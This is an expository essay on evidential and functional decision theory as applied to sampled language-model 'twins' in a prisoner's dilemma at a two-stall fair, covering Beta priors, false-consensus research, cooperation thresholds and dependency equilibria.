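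The fair has only two stalls, but the operator could run the model any number of times with fresh random draws. The two cards are therefore the start of a series that could continue forever, so the theorem applies. It would not apply if she made the draws depend on each other. For example, she could give one instance a random number u between 0 and 1 and the other 1 − u, and have each hold if its number is below p. At p = 0.5, the stalls would then always post different cards.

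### The Beta priors and the rule of succession

To get numbers, we need a particular prior. The usual choice for an unknown probability is a *Beta distribution*, which has two positive parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Its mean is a/(a + b). A hold multiplies the density by p and a slash multiplies it by 1 − p, so a hold turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + 1, b) and a slash turns it into Beta(a, b + 1). The chance that the twin holds is the mean of the new distribution:

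P(twin holds | I hold) = (a + 1) / (a + b + 1)

P(twin holds | I slash) = a / (a + b + 1)

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

The table gives the results for five priors with a mean of 0.5:

| Prior | Twin holds if I hold | Twin holds if I slash | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p known to be 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1/3 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.08 | about 0.83 |
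| All or nothing (p is 0 or 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The uniform prior treats every value of p as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use when they know little, is U-shaped and favours values near 0 and 1. The chance that p lies within 0.01 of 0 or 1 is 2% under the uniform prior, 13% under the Jeffreys prior and 64% under Beta(0.1, 0.1). An instance with the all-or-nothing prior is certain that the model always gives the same answer to this prompt but has no idea which answer.

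Whether an evidential theorist holds at a given ρ depends on the payoffs, and which prior an instance ought to have depends on how such models behave. The assumption that a twin "will do whatever I do" is true only in the last row of the table.

For Beta priors, ρ depends on a + b and not on the mean. The mean does affect how much each action changes the prediction about the twin, and the less likely action changes it more. For example, Beta(1.8, 0.2) has a mean of 0.9 and a ρ of 1/3. If the instance holds, the probability that its twin holds rises only from 0.90 to 0.93, but if it slashes, the probability falls to 0.60.

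Under the uniform prior, someone who has seen k holds in n runs should give the next run a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

of being a hold. This is the *rule of succession*. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain it with an urn that contains 100 red and blue chips in an unknown proportion. There are 101 possible urns, from all red to all blue, and each starts with a probability of 0.0099. Drawing one blue chip makes the mostly blue urns more likely. The urn with 80 blue chips, for instance, rises to 0.0099 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.0158, while the all-red urn drops to zero. Averaging over all the urns gives a 0.67 chance that the next chip is blue. After two blue chips in a row the figure is 0.75, and after three it is 0.80, so each further chip adds less than the one before.

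Earlier runs weaken the evidence from an instance's own action in the same way. If the instance has seen k holds in n runs, its prior has become Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and

ρ = 1 / (a + b + n + 1)

| Starting prior | No earlier runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.077 | 0.0097 |
| Jeffreys | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.0098 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.089 | 0.0099 |

The choice of prior makes a large difference for an instance with no record, but almost none for one that has seen ten runs. If the operator puts the record of earlier runs in the prompt, however, the prompt is no longer the one that produced the record, and p may have changed. The two instances are still twins, since both read the same record, but the earlier runs are evidence about a slightly different distribution. Each instance's own action is therefore somewhat stronger evidence about its twin's action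 than the formula implies.

### People who treat themselves as a sample of one

Psychologists have long studied the same inference in people. Krueger and Clement trace the research back to 1931, when Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in an exam expected more cheating from others. In the best-known study, *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board with a message such as "Repent". Whether they agreed or refused, students thought that a clear majority of others would make the same choice, according to an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

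Ross and colleagues considered this a bias. The two groups were estimating the same number, so at least one had to be wrong. Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that estimates can be wrong without being unreasonable. Each student has one piece of data the others lack, which is what he or she would do. Under a uniform prior, this should put the two groups' estimates 33 percentage points apart. Dawes (1999) gave a more general reason. People accept that a common behaviour is more likely to turn up in any one person. Correlation is symmetric, so finding a behaviour in one person is evidence that it is common, even if that person is oneself.

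Dawes also argued that anyone who ignores a sample of one would have to ignore samples of every size. If the first observation is ignored because it carries no information, the second effectively becomes the first and must be ignored too, and so on.

Real estimates often differ by about as much as his calculation suggests. The research blog Data Colada describes a survey in which people who had bought laundry detergent guessed that 69% of others had too, while those who had not bought any guessed 29%. The true figure was 42%. The 40-point gap between the guesses is between the gaps calculated from the uniform and Jeffreys priors.

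Hoch's *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (1987) examined the usual assumption that people predict others badly because they rely too much on their own attitudes. Krueger and Clement cite Hoch for the opposing point that people who project their own answers onto others tend to be more accurate than those who don't, because most people are in the majority on most questions.

Krueger and Clement then tested whether people reason statistically or merely arrive at similar answers. In their first experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, and later estimated how many people in general would agree. For all 40 statements, those who agreed gave the higher average estimate. Warning students about the bias didn't remove it, nor did showing them the true percentage after every answer. But projecting their own answers onto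 others also made the students' estimates slightly more accurate. The correlation between the estimates and the true percentages was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 once Krueger and Clement controlled for the students' own answers.

Another experiment gave 97 students a second data point. Each said whether the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" was true of them, and then learned how another student, supposedly chosen at random, had answered. The two answers should count equally and roughly cancel out when they conflict, but students who agreed while the other disagreed estimated 59% agreement, and those in the opposite position estimated 47%. Overall, a student's own answer shifted the estimate by 21 points and the other student's answer by less than 10.

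The last experiment compared students' estimates about urns with their estimates about people. Of 97 students who imagined drawing one blue chip from an urn of unknown composition, 75% left their estimate of the share of blue chips at 50%, while the rule of succession gives 67%. Another 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had complied. Those who said they would have complied themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than the rest. The students then learned that 20 students met at random had all complied. With a uniform prior, the formula above gives a remaining gap of 1/23, or about 4 points, but the actual gap was 15 points.

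People therefore ignore a single chip that they should count, and they still rely heavily on their own choice when it should carry almost no weight. Krueger and Clement conclude that the habit is egocentric and looks Bayesian only when no other information is available. This weakens the claim that people carry out Dawes's calculation, but it doesn't weaken the calculation itself. An instance with no other information about p is in the situation where the habit and the calculation agree best.

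Krueger (2008), in *Methodological individualism in experimental games*, describes prisoner's dilemma players who predict the other player's choice twice, once for each choice they could make themselves, and cooperate if those predictions give cooperation the higher expected value. He stresses that such players don't have to believe they can make anyone else cooperate. According to the review in *Evidential Equilibria* (2015), cooperators think the other player will cooperate with probability 0.6 to 0.7, and defectors think the other player will defect with probability in the same range. The two groups' expectations of cooperation therefore differ by 0.2 to 0.4, a range that includes the difference of 1/3 given by a uniform prior.

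But these are differences between people, and ρ compares two suppositions by the same agent. A trusting person might cooperate because they already expect cooperation, without learning anything from the choice. Krueger and Acevedo (2007), in *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that players who project their own attitudes onto others are more likely to cooperate. This fits Krueger's account, but it doesn't settle whether the expectation or the choice comes first.

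A game in which the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player gives better evidence. In *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016) asked 703 people to imagine playing such a game, most with painful electric shocks and the rest with pleasant electrical stimulation. In the shock version, a volunteer gets one shock whatever the other person does. Someone who abstains gets no shocks if the other person volunteers and two if nobody does. A self-interested player who expects the other to volunteer should therefore abstain. Participants estimated the probability that they would volunteer and the probability that the other person would, for each of five people ranging from their closest friend or relative to an acquaintance.

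The two probabilities rose and fell together. Among participants facing shocks, each extra point of their own willingness went with 0.55 extra points of willingness expected from the closest person, and somewhat less from more distant people. When Krueger and colleagues told 296 other participants that the partner was either 80% or 20% likely to volunteer, the relationship reversed, and participants were about 23 points less willing in the 80% case. People who are given an expectation thus lean towards the opposite choice, which the game rewards. This makes it more plausible that the matching expectations in the earlier study came from people's own choices, although a wish to treat close friends as they would treat us could also explain part of the pattern.

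*Evidential Equilibria* calls this way of thinking a heuristic rather than a valid form of inference. Its example is a Calvinist who believes that God decided at the beginning of time whom to save, and who works hard because hard work is a sign of being chosen. Idleness would be more pleasant whether or not the believer is saved, so logic seems to favour it. This is the dominance argument again, which concerns what the believer should do and doesn't show that the believer would be wrong to see hard work as a sign.

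### Is one's own act a fair sample?

A more serious objection to the inference itself is that people do not draw themselves at random from the human population, and they often have reason to think they are unusual. Krueger and Clement note that a statistician can ignore the source of an observation only if it was sampled at random. In one of their examples, a woman enjoys Bergman films and thinks they are more popular than her fiancé thinks they are. If she also knows that her tastes are odd, her enjoyment is poor evidence about the public's. Krueger and Clement's participants seem not to have allowed for this, since those with typical answers projected no more than those with atypical ones.

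The formula for ρ shows what goes wrong. Two people do not share one p. Each has a separate probability of cooperating, p_A and p_B. If the means are equal, the correlation between their acts is

ρ = Cov(p_A, p_B) / [m(1 − m)]

The numerator is now the covariance between the two probabilities, which measures how much we can learn about one person's probability from the other's. If the prior for each person is uniform and the correlation between p_A and p_B is 0.5, ρ is 1/6 instead of 1/3. If the two people's dispositions are independent, ρ is zero, however uncertain each person is about what they will do.

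For twins, p_A and p_B are the same number, so the covariance is Var(p). The sampler uses separate random draws for the two actions, but both come from exactly the same distribution. An instance therefore doesn't have to be typical of language models, or even of its own model on other prompts, for its action to be evidence about its twin's. These draws meet the conditions for random sampling better than most samples in the social sciences do.

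A critic may still object that an instance chooses its action, whereas a chip is drawn from an urn at random. Someone who looks into the urn and deliberately picks a blue chip learns nothing from that pick about how many blue chips there are. Perhaps an instance that holds because holding would be good news likewise learns nothing from its action about the distribution.

But an instance cannot choose without the sampler, because its deliberation is itself sampled text. If an instance decides to hold because holding would be good news about its twin, then this model, given this prompt, sometimes decides to hold for that reason, and the twin had the same chance of doing so. The person at the urn is different because what she sees does not affect anyone else's draw.

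The remaining assumption is that the other stall runs the same weights with the same prompt and settings. A different temperature alone would weaken the link. Suppose the whole answer is one token, and the instance thinks the logit of HOLD is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than the logit of SLASH. At temperature 1, the probability p of HOLD is 0.88 or 0.12, and the correlation ρ between twins is 0.58. If the other stall runs at temperature 2, the instance there holds with probability 0.73 or 0.27. Whether the first instance's card shows HOLD or SLASH then changes the chance that its neighbour holds by only 0.35, rather than 0.58.

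The instance may also doubt that its neighbour is a twin. If it gives a probability of t to the neighbour being a twin, and would otherwise regard the two cards as unrelated, the correlation drops from ρ to t × ρ, provided that its own card isn't evidence about who the neighbour is. With a uniform prior and a 60% chance of facing a twin, the correlation is 0.2. People seem to make a similar adjustment. *Evidential Equilibria* cites work by Acevedo and Krueger in which players drew conclusions from their own choices about human partners but not about non-human ones.

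Even with exact twins, an operator can break the link between the two instances' actions by filtering the outputs. If the neighbouring stall's owner reruns the model until it holds and posts only that answer, the card will show HOLD as long as p, the probability of holding, is above zero. The first instance's choice is still evidence about p, but no longer about the price next door.

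## How strong the evidence must be before evidential theory cooperates

An instance that is unsure of p, the probability that the model holds, expects its twin to lean the same way as itself. An evidential decision theorist needs more than this to hold, because holding lowers its own stall's payoff whatever the twin does. Holding must raise the probability it gives to the twin holding by enough to make up for that loss, and the increase needed depends on the payoffs.

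### The threshold

Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R the payoff for joint cooperation, P the payoff for joint defection and S the payoff for cooperating alone, with T > R > P > S. Before it acts, the instance gives its twin a probability m of holding. When it supposes that it has acted, it gives weight ρ to its own action and weight 1 − ρ to m. It therefore expects the twin to hold with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)m if it holds itself, and (1 − ρ)m if it slashes. The two actions are worth

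holding: ρR + (1 − ρ)[mR + (1 − m)S]

slashing: ρP + (1 − ρ)[mT + (1 − m)P]

These are the same values the instance would get if its twin copied it with probability ρ and otherwise held with probability m. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

holding − slashing = ρ(R − P) − (1 − ρ)g, where g = m(T − R) + (1 − m)(P − S)

Here g is what the instance would gain by defecting if its action were no evidence about its twin, and R − P is what it would gain by cooperating if its twin always did the same. An evidential theorist therefore cooperates when

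ρ > g / (R − P + g)

A footnote in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* states the rule in terms of variance. For evidential theory to cooperate, the variance that comes from not knowing p, divided by the variance that would remain if the instance knew p, must exceed g / (R − P).

With the standard payoffs, T − R, P − S and R − P are all 1. So g is 1 whatever m is, and the instance holds only if ρ is above 1/2. The table gives the results for priors with a mean of 0.5:

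| Prior | ρ | Value of holding | Value of slashing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p known to be 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | slash |
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | slash |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | either |
| p = 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 | hold |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 | hold |
| All or nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | hold |

An instance with a uniform prior slashes, even though it thinks its twin is twice as likely to hold when the instance holds as when it slashes. An instance holds only if it thinks the model leans strongly one way but doesn't know which. For example, if it considers two values of p equally likely, and they are equally far above and below 0.5, it holds only if they are more extreme than about 0.85 and 0.15.

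A larger payoff for defecting alone raises the threshold. In some of the games used to train Kimi, this payoff was 10 instead of 2. At m = 0.5, g is then 5 and ρ has to exceed 5/6. The Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior has a ρ of exactly 5/6, so an instance with this prior is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, even though it expects its twin to match it 92% of the time.

The threshold now also depends on the prior mean, m. Slashing gains 9 against a twin that holds but only 1 against a twin that slashes, so the more an instance trusts its twin to hold, the more it expects to gain from slashing. The threshold rises from 0.64 at m = 0.1 to 0.89 at m = 0.9.

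### Paying a cost to give a benefit

The rule is simplest when cooperating means paying a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Defecting saves c whatever the twin does, so g = c, and the condition becomes

ρ > c / b

Holding at the standard fair lowers the holder's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so the threshold is again 1/2. Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology has the same form, with the genetic relatedness of two animals in place of ρ.

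Suppose that holding loses a stall 1 and gains the other stall 10, so an instance holds only if ρ exceeds 1/10. With a uniform prior and n earlier runs on record, ρ is 1/(n + 3). If the instance has seen 6 runs, ρ is 1/9 and it holds. If it has seen 7, it is indifferent, and if it has seen 8, ρ is 1/11 and it slashes.

What happened in those runs doesn't affect the choice. The record changes m a great deal, but m affects both options equally when the cost is fixed. If all 6 earlier instances slashed, holding is worth 1.22 and slashing 1.11, so the instance holds although it has never seen the model do so. With 8 earlier instances that all held, the instance expects its twin to hold but still slashes, because slashing is worth 8.18 and holding 8.09.

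This is true of Beta priors, but with other priors a surprising record can strengthen the evidence from an instance's own action. For example, the instance with a ρ of 0.49 is 99% sure that p is 0.01 and gives the remaining 1% to 0.99. If it learns that one earlier run held, the two values become equally probable and ρ rises to 0.96.

More often, a record weakens this evidence, and seeing it can leave both stalls worse off. Two instances that have each seen 6 runs both hold and earn 9 each, while two that have each seen 8 both slash and earn nothing. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* uses an example with the same outcome to show that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". Twenty people play a similar game by post, and a postal worker who predicts their replies almost perfectly tells each player what the others will choose. Each player's own choice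 then reveals almost nothing new about the others' choices, so they all defect, and they would do so even if the postal worker had told them that everyone else was cooperating.

### Many twins

Suppose that an instance pays c once and each of N twins receives b. If it holds, each twin's chance of holding is higher by ρ than if it slashes, so it expects Nρ more twins to hold. Each of them gives it b, and it should hold when

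ρ > c / (Nb)

In the game from Oesterheld's story, adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the case for cooperating depends heavily on the number of players. Each of the 20 players either gives every other player $2 or takes $5 for herself. With only one other player, even perfect copies should take the money, since cooperating would give up $5 to receive $2. With 19 others, the threshold is 5/38, or about 0.13. If the players were twins with a uniform prior, each would expect $25.33 from cooperating and $17.67 from defecting.

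Even very weak evidence can be enough if there are many twins. An instance that considers p equally likely to be 0.69 or 0.71 has a ρ of about 0.0005 and slashes against a single twin at the standard fair. It would hold if it had more than 1,050 twins, its holding brought 2 to each of them, and each twin's holding brought 2 to it. An instance that knows p exactly has a ρ of zero, so adding twins gives it no evidential reason to hold.

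Oesterheld applies this multiplication to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of agents who reason roughly as we do. If one person's cooperation is evidence that raises the probability of cooperation by one percentage point for each of a billion agents, the expected number of cooperators rises by 10 million. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, expresses the same point as an equation for n agents, in which an agent's expected utility is what it provides for itself plus n − 1 times what it expects from each other agent. When n is large, the agent can ignore the first term.

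This may look like Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs every ordinary consideration. Oesterheld replies that the reward is nearly certain as long as the other agents decide mostly independently of one another, because many small independent chances almost guarantee some successes. This reply doesn't fit twins well, since they all share one p.

For example, an instance may be almost certain that p is 0.5 but assign a probability of 1 in 100,000 to the model always answering this prompt the same way, with either answer equally likely. Its ρ is then 0.00001. With a million twins, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the instance should expect 10 more twins to cooperate if it holds than if it doesn't. Those 10 are worth 20, so under the rule it should hold. But the whole gain comes from the 1-in-100,000 possibility that every twin does the same thing. Anyone who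 refuses to act on such small probabilities should also refuse to act on this one, however many twins there are.

A larger group also doesn't lower the threshold if its members share the benefit. In a three-player public goods game that Kundu and colleagues use, each contribution of 1 grows to 1.5, which all three players divide equally. A contributor gets back 0.5, for a net loss of 0.5, while each of the other two gains 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 / (2 × 0.5) = 1/2, the same as for two players at the fair.

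### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold in a different way. They define a *similarity equilibrium* to describe how language models reason when told how similar they are to their opponent. All players start with the same strategy. A player who considers switching assumes that each other player makes the same switch with probability β and otherwise keeps the original strategy. (Kundu and colleagues write b, but we use β to avoid confusion with the benefit.) The players are in equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching.

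If both stalls at the standard fair slash, each earns 0. Switching to holding is worth β × 1 + (1 − β) × (−1) = 2β − 1, which is positive when β is above 1/2. If both stalls hold, each earns 1, and switching to slashing is worth β × 0 + (1 − β) × 2 = 2 − 2β, which exceeds 1 when β is below 1/2. So holding is the only equilibrium when β is above 1/2, and slashing is the only one when β is below it. When the benefit is 5 or 10 times the cost, the threshold falls to 1/5 or 1/10, matching c/b.

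However, ρ measures how strongly one sampled action is evidence about another, while β is the chance that the other player changes its strategy in the same way, and a strategy can itself be a probability of holding. Kundu and colleagues set β to 1 for exact copies, which must then follow whatever strategy is best when both follow it. But if twins know p, ρ is 0 even when β is 1.

The two thresholds differ when the temptation rises to 10. Suppose both stalls always slash, and one instance considers holding with a small probability ε. It expects its twin's probability of holding to rise by βε. It loses about ε from holding alone and gains about 10βε from slashing while its twin holds, so it benefits from the change when β is above 1/10. An evidential theorist choosing a single action, and nearly sure that its twin will slash, needs a ρ above 1/2 to hold. Both thresholds are 1/2 at the standard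 fair only because the loss from holding there doesn't depend on what the twin does.

For groups, Kundu and colleagues assume that each other player joins a switch independently, but twins who share an unknown p are correlated with one another as well as with the instance that is choosing. With a uniform prior, an instance that holds expects each of ten twins to hold with probability 2/3. If their choices were independent, all ten would hold only 1.7% of the time. The probability is actually 1/6, because a high p makes every twin likely to hold. The correlation among twins doesn't affect the threshold when each extra cooperator adds the same amount, but it matters a great deal when a project succeeds only if everyone joins.

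A similarity score of 60% can therefore support opposite choices, depending on what it measures. While testing early versions of their prompt, Kundu and colleagues found that some models treated such a score as a correlation between answers and others as the chance that both players sample from the same distribution. A correlation of 0.6 is above the threshold of 1/2, so an instance should hold. A 60% chance of facing a twin gives a correlation of 0.2 under the uniform prior used earlier, so the instance should slash. Kundu and colleagues rewrote the prompt to refer to how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions.

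They offer the equilibrium as a description of how models behave and don't try to settle whether an ideal agent should follow it. They note that following it requires accepting some evidential reasoning, since a causal theorist defects at every β. They also warn that a score justifies cooperation only if it is real evidence about how the other player will act.

### Dependency equilibria

Game theorists usually look for Nash equilibria, in which each player does the best it can given what the others do. They normally assume that the players' choices are probabilistically independent. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, drops this assumption. A *dependency equilibrium* is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions in which each player's every action with positive probability has the highest expected payoff for that player, conditional on taking it.

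Spohn's prisoner's dilemma is the standard fair with 1 added to every payoff, which changes nothing about the choice. In one family of equilibria, each player holds with probability x, and the joint probabilities are:

| | Twin holds | Twin slashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Instance holds** | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| **Instance slashes** | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

An instance that holds expects its twin to hold with probability (1 + x)/2, while one that slashes expects its twin to hold with probability x/2. The difference is 1/2 for every x between 0 and 1, which equals the threshold for ρ. The two must be equal because an instance that sometimes holds and sometimes slashes can be in equilibrium only if both actions look equally good. At x = 0.5, the four pairs of actions have probabilities 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8, the same as under the Jeffreys prior.

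At one end of the family both players always hold, and at the other both always slash. In each case the other action has probability zero, so its conditional payoff is undefined. Spohn avoids this by treating the equilibrium as the limit of a sequence of distributions in which every outcome is possible. Joint holding counts as an equilibrium because, in such a sequence, slashing can be rare but still indicate that the other player is slashing too.

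Many outcomes are therefore dependency equilibria. Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025), in *Elliptic curves in game theory*, show that every two-player prisoner's dilemma of this symmetric kind has infinitely many dependency equilibria that are better for both players than joint defection. Treutlein generalises a result of Spohn's and proves, for a broad class of games, that any outcome that is better than a Nash equilibrium for some players and worse for none is a dependency equilibrium. Joint defection is also a dependency equilibrium. If cooperation is a dependency equilibrium, some coherent set of beliefs supports it, but it doesn't follow that a given player ought to have those beliefs. For twins, the prior over p determines which beliefs a player should have, because it fixes how strongly the two actions depend on each other.

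Spohn compares his dependency equilibrium with Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, which also allows the players' actions to depend on each other. In Aumann's version, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player their own action. The players are in equilibrium if neither wants to disobey. A player who considers disobeying keeps the same beliefs about what the other was told, so slashing always looks better. Joint slashing is therefore the only correlated equilibrium at the fair. In a dependency equilibrium, by contrast, a player who considers a different action also expects different behaviour from the other player.

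Spohn had the idea 24 years before his 2007 paper but set it aside because he doubted that it made sense, since it seemed to require each player's action to cause the other's. He later decided that a common cause could also make the actions dependent. *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, argues that causal independence does not imply probabilistic independence. The two prisoners in the original story have committed crimes together for years, so their ways of thinking may have shaped each other long before the police separated them. It is hard to say how strong that link would be. Twins have a much more definite common cause in their weights, prompt and settings, but it makes their actions probabilistically dependent only while they don't know p.

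### When the choice depends on the prior

At the standard fair, an instance that follows evidential theory should slash under the uniform prior, is indifferent under the Jeffreys prior and should hold under the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior. Each of these priors could be taken to describe ignorance. A critic may reasonably doubt advice that depends on the choice of prior, which most people would make by convention.

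The doubt is weaker when the benefit is large. The table shows the largest number of earlier runs that an instance can have seen and still hold, if holding costs 1:

| Starting prior | Benefit 2 | Benefit 10 | Benefit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | never holds | 6 | 96 |
| Jeffreys | never strictly prefers to hold | 7 | 97 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 8 | 98 |

With no earlier runs, all three priors favour holding if the benefit is more than three times the cost, and slashing if it is less than 1.2 times the cost. The standard payoffs lie between these limits, where the prior matters most.

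Other priors can be just as sensitive to small changes near the threshold. For the instance that is 99% sure that p is 0.01, slashing leads by 0.02. If it were 98.9% sure and gave the remaining 1.1% to a p of 0.99, holding would lead by 0.03. The two options are worth almost the same near the threshold, so the instance expects its choice to make little difference. But the stalls may earn 1 each or nothing, depending on which side of the threshold their instances fall.

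All decisions under uncertainty depend on priors to some extent, but this usually matters less as evidence accumulates, because people who start with different priors come to agree. They also come to agree here, but only because ρ shrinks towards zero for all of them as they learn more about p. With enough data, every evidential theorist will slash, but the data won't show which of them was right to hold or slash at the start.

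A survey of many models and prompts could reveal ρ, though repeating the fair would not. If most models nearly always gave the same answer to any one prompt, but the answer varied from prompt to prompt, an instance with a new prompt should have a U-shaped prior and a high ρ. If most models gave mixed answers to the same prompt, ρ should be low. The average rate of holding is not enough to determine ρ. An average of 95% is consistent with a ρ of 1, if models always hold on 95% of prompts and never on the rest, and with a ρ of 0, if they hold with probability 0.95 on every prompt.

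Several of the models Kundu and colleagues tested gave the same answer in all ten samples at most of the similarity levels, which favours the U-shaped prior. But if an instance knows which model it is and how that model treats similar prompts, results pooled across models and prompts may no longer describe its uncertainty.

Oesterheld thinks that questions about how strongly decisions correlate probably have correct answers, even if those answers depend on priors. The answers would follow from a full theory of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself, but no such theory is available yet. Without one, or a survey that fits its situation, an instance at the standard fair has no firm reason to prefer the Jeffreys prior to the uniform one, so it gets no firm advice from evidential theory. But if holding brings the other stall ten times what it costs, an instance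 with no record to go on can hold without first choosing among the three priors in the table.

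## The functional view: setting the output of a shared computation

Applying functional decision theory (FDT) to an instance's choice doesn't require a prior over p, because an FDT agent doesn't treat its action as evidence. The agent chooses as if it were setting its function's output everywhere the function is computed, so it holds against a deterministic copy. Against a sampled twin, its choice depends on whether the random draw is part of the function's input, part of the function's output, or neither.

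### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows and would have written something different if the result had been different. A coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

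An FDT agent that imagines a different output also changes everything that depends on the function in this way, and keeps the rest of the world fixed. The three theories can be written as three ways to calculate the expected payoff V of an action a, when the agent has observed x:

evidential: E(V | x, action = a)

causal: E(V | x, do(action = a))

functional: E(V | do(F(x) = a))

Here "do" means setting a variable directly and updating only what depends on it. F(x) is the output of the agent's decision function for input x. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) summarizes the change from the causal formula as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

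Evidential and causal theorists use the observation x to rule out possibilities, while an FDT agent uses x only to identify which output it is setting.

### Why the action need not be evidence

In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check. If she nearly always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray has hit her, so an evidential theorist takes the $1. An FDT agent takes the $100, because the ray doesn't depend on the output of her decision function.

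An FDT agent also doesn't change her mind once she knows what she will do. In Newcomb's problem, even if she is almost certain that she will take only the closed box, and 99% sure that it is full, she still leaves the other box behind. When she imagines taking both, she imagines her function having a different output, which the predictor would probably have foreseen.

An instance that knows p has no evidential reason to hold, but it may still have a functional one. Someone who knows what one calculator shows can still see that another calculator's display depends on the same sum. Strong evidence alone doesn't give an FDT agent a reason to hold. Suppose the next stall runs an unrelated model that has matched this one on a thousand similar prompts. An evidential theorist could treat her own card as evidence about her neighbour's, but an FDT agent would ignore the match unless she thought the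 two models shared some computation.

### The random number as an input

*New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents as deterministic functions from goals and observations to actions. A footnote extends this to mixed strategies by making a random number one of the agent's sensory inputs.

On this description, an instance computes F(sheet, u) for its own random number u, while its twin computes the same function for a different number. To compare the options, let a be the chance that the instance holds and b the chance that its twin does. Holding costs an instance's own stall 1 and brings the other stall 2, so the expected profit is

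2b − a

If the instance sets its own output to "hold", a rises from 0 to 1 and b stays the same. Nothing connects the two outputs, so the FDT agent slashes, as a causal theorist would.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) treats responses to different inputs as separate choices. In its simulation, agents play a prisoner's dilemma after each receives an unreliable signal of the other's type. An FDT agent chooses its response to the signal it received and keeps its responses to other signals fixed. Suppose signals are 90% accurate and the three types of player are equally common. An agent whose signal indicates another FDT agent then has an 81% chance of facing an FDT agent that received the same signal. Because those two agents must act alike, the agent cooperates. When signals are accurate 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect.

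A random number is like a signal that twins almost never share. If it has N equally likely values, the twin draws the same one with probability 1/N, and holding gains 2/N − 1. The gain is 1 in the deterministic case, where N is 1, but 0 when N is 2 and −0.8 when N is 10. A real sampler has so many possible draws that the gain is practically −1, unless the operator gives both instances the same seed.

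This calculation takes the instance's own number as given, but the functional formula doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave behind the $1,000 in the other. An FDT agent who sees two full boxes still leaves the $1,000, because the agent considers how well this response does overall, including in cases where one box would have been empty.

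An instance can evaluate its response to the number u in the same way. Holding on u lowers the instance's payoff by 1 if it draws u and raises its payoff by 2 if its twin draws u. Each case has probability 1/N, so holding on u raises its expected payoff by 2/N − 1/N = 1/N. The same is true of every other number, so the instance always holds. An FDT agent therefore slashes against a sampled twin only if it updates on its own random number, as Topper's agents update on their signals.

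Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single action. They set it aside to keep their paper simple, and say that the difference seems to matter only when there are several agents. In this version, the instance chooses the share p of random numbers on which both twins hold. Its profit is 2p − p = p, so it holds on all of them.

Readers disagree about which version to apply. One participant in debates about updateless theory complained that FDT had mystifyingly stopped optimising whole policies, as a later version of UDT had done. This is true of the formula above but not of the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. A commenter on the research note about Kimi K2.6, who generally favours FDT, thinks it should probably recommend defection in the note's games between sampled twins. That would be correct for an agent that updates on its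 random number and then sets a single action.

Calling the random number an input is also somewhat artificial, because only the sampler uses it, not the network. But the network does read the tokens already sampled, so if an instance reasons in writing first, its input by the time it answers almost certainly differs from its twin's.

### The probability as the output

In Topper's account of mixed strategies, two agents that both decide to toss a coin may act differently, but each reached that decision deterministically. Topper therefore includes mixed actions, such as tossing a coin, among the function's possible outputs.

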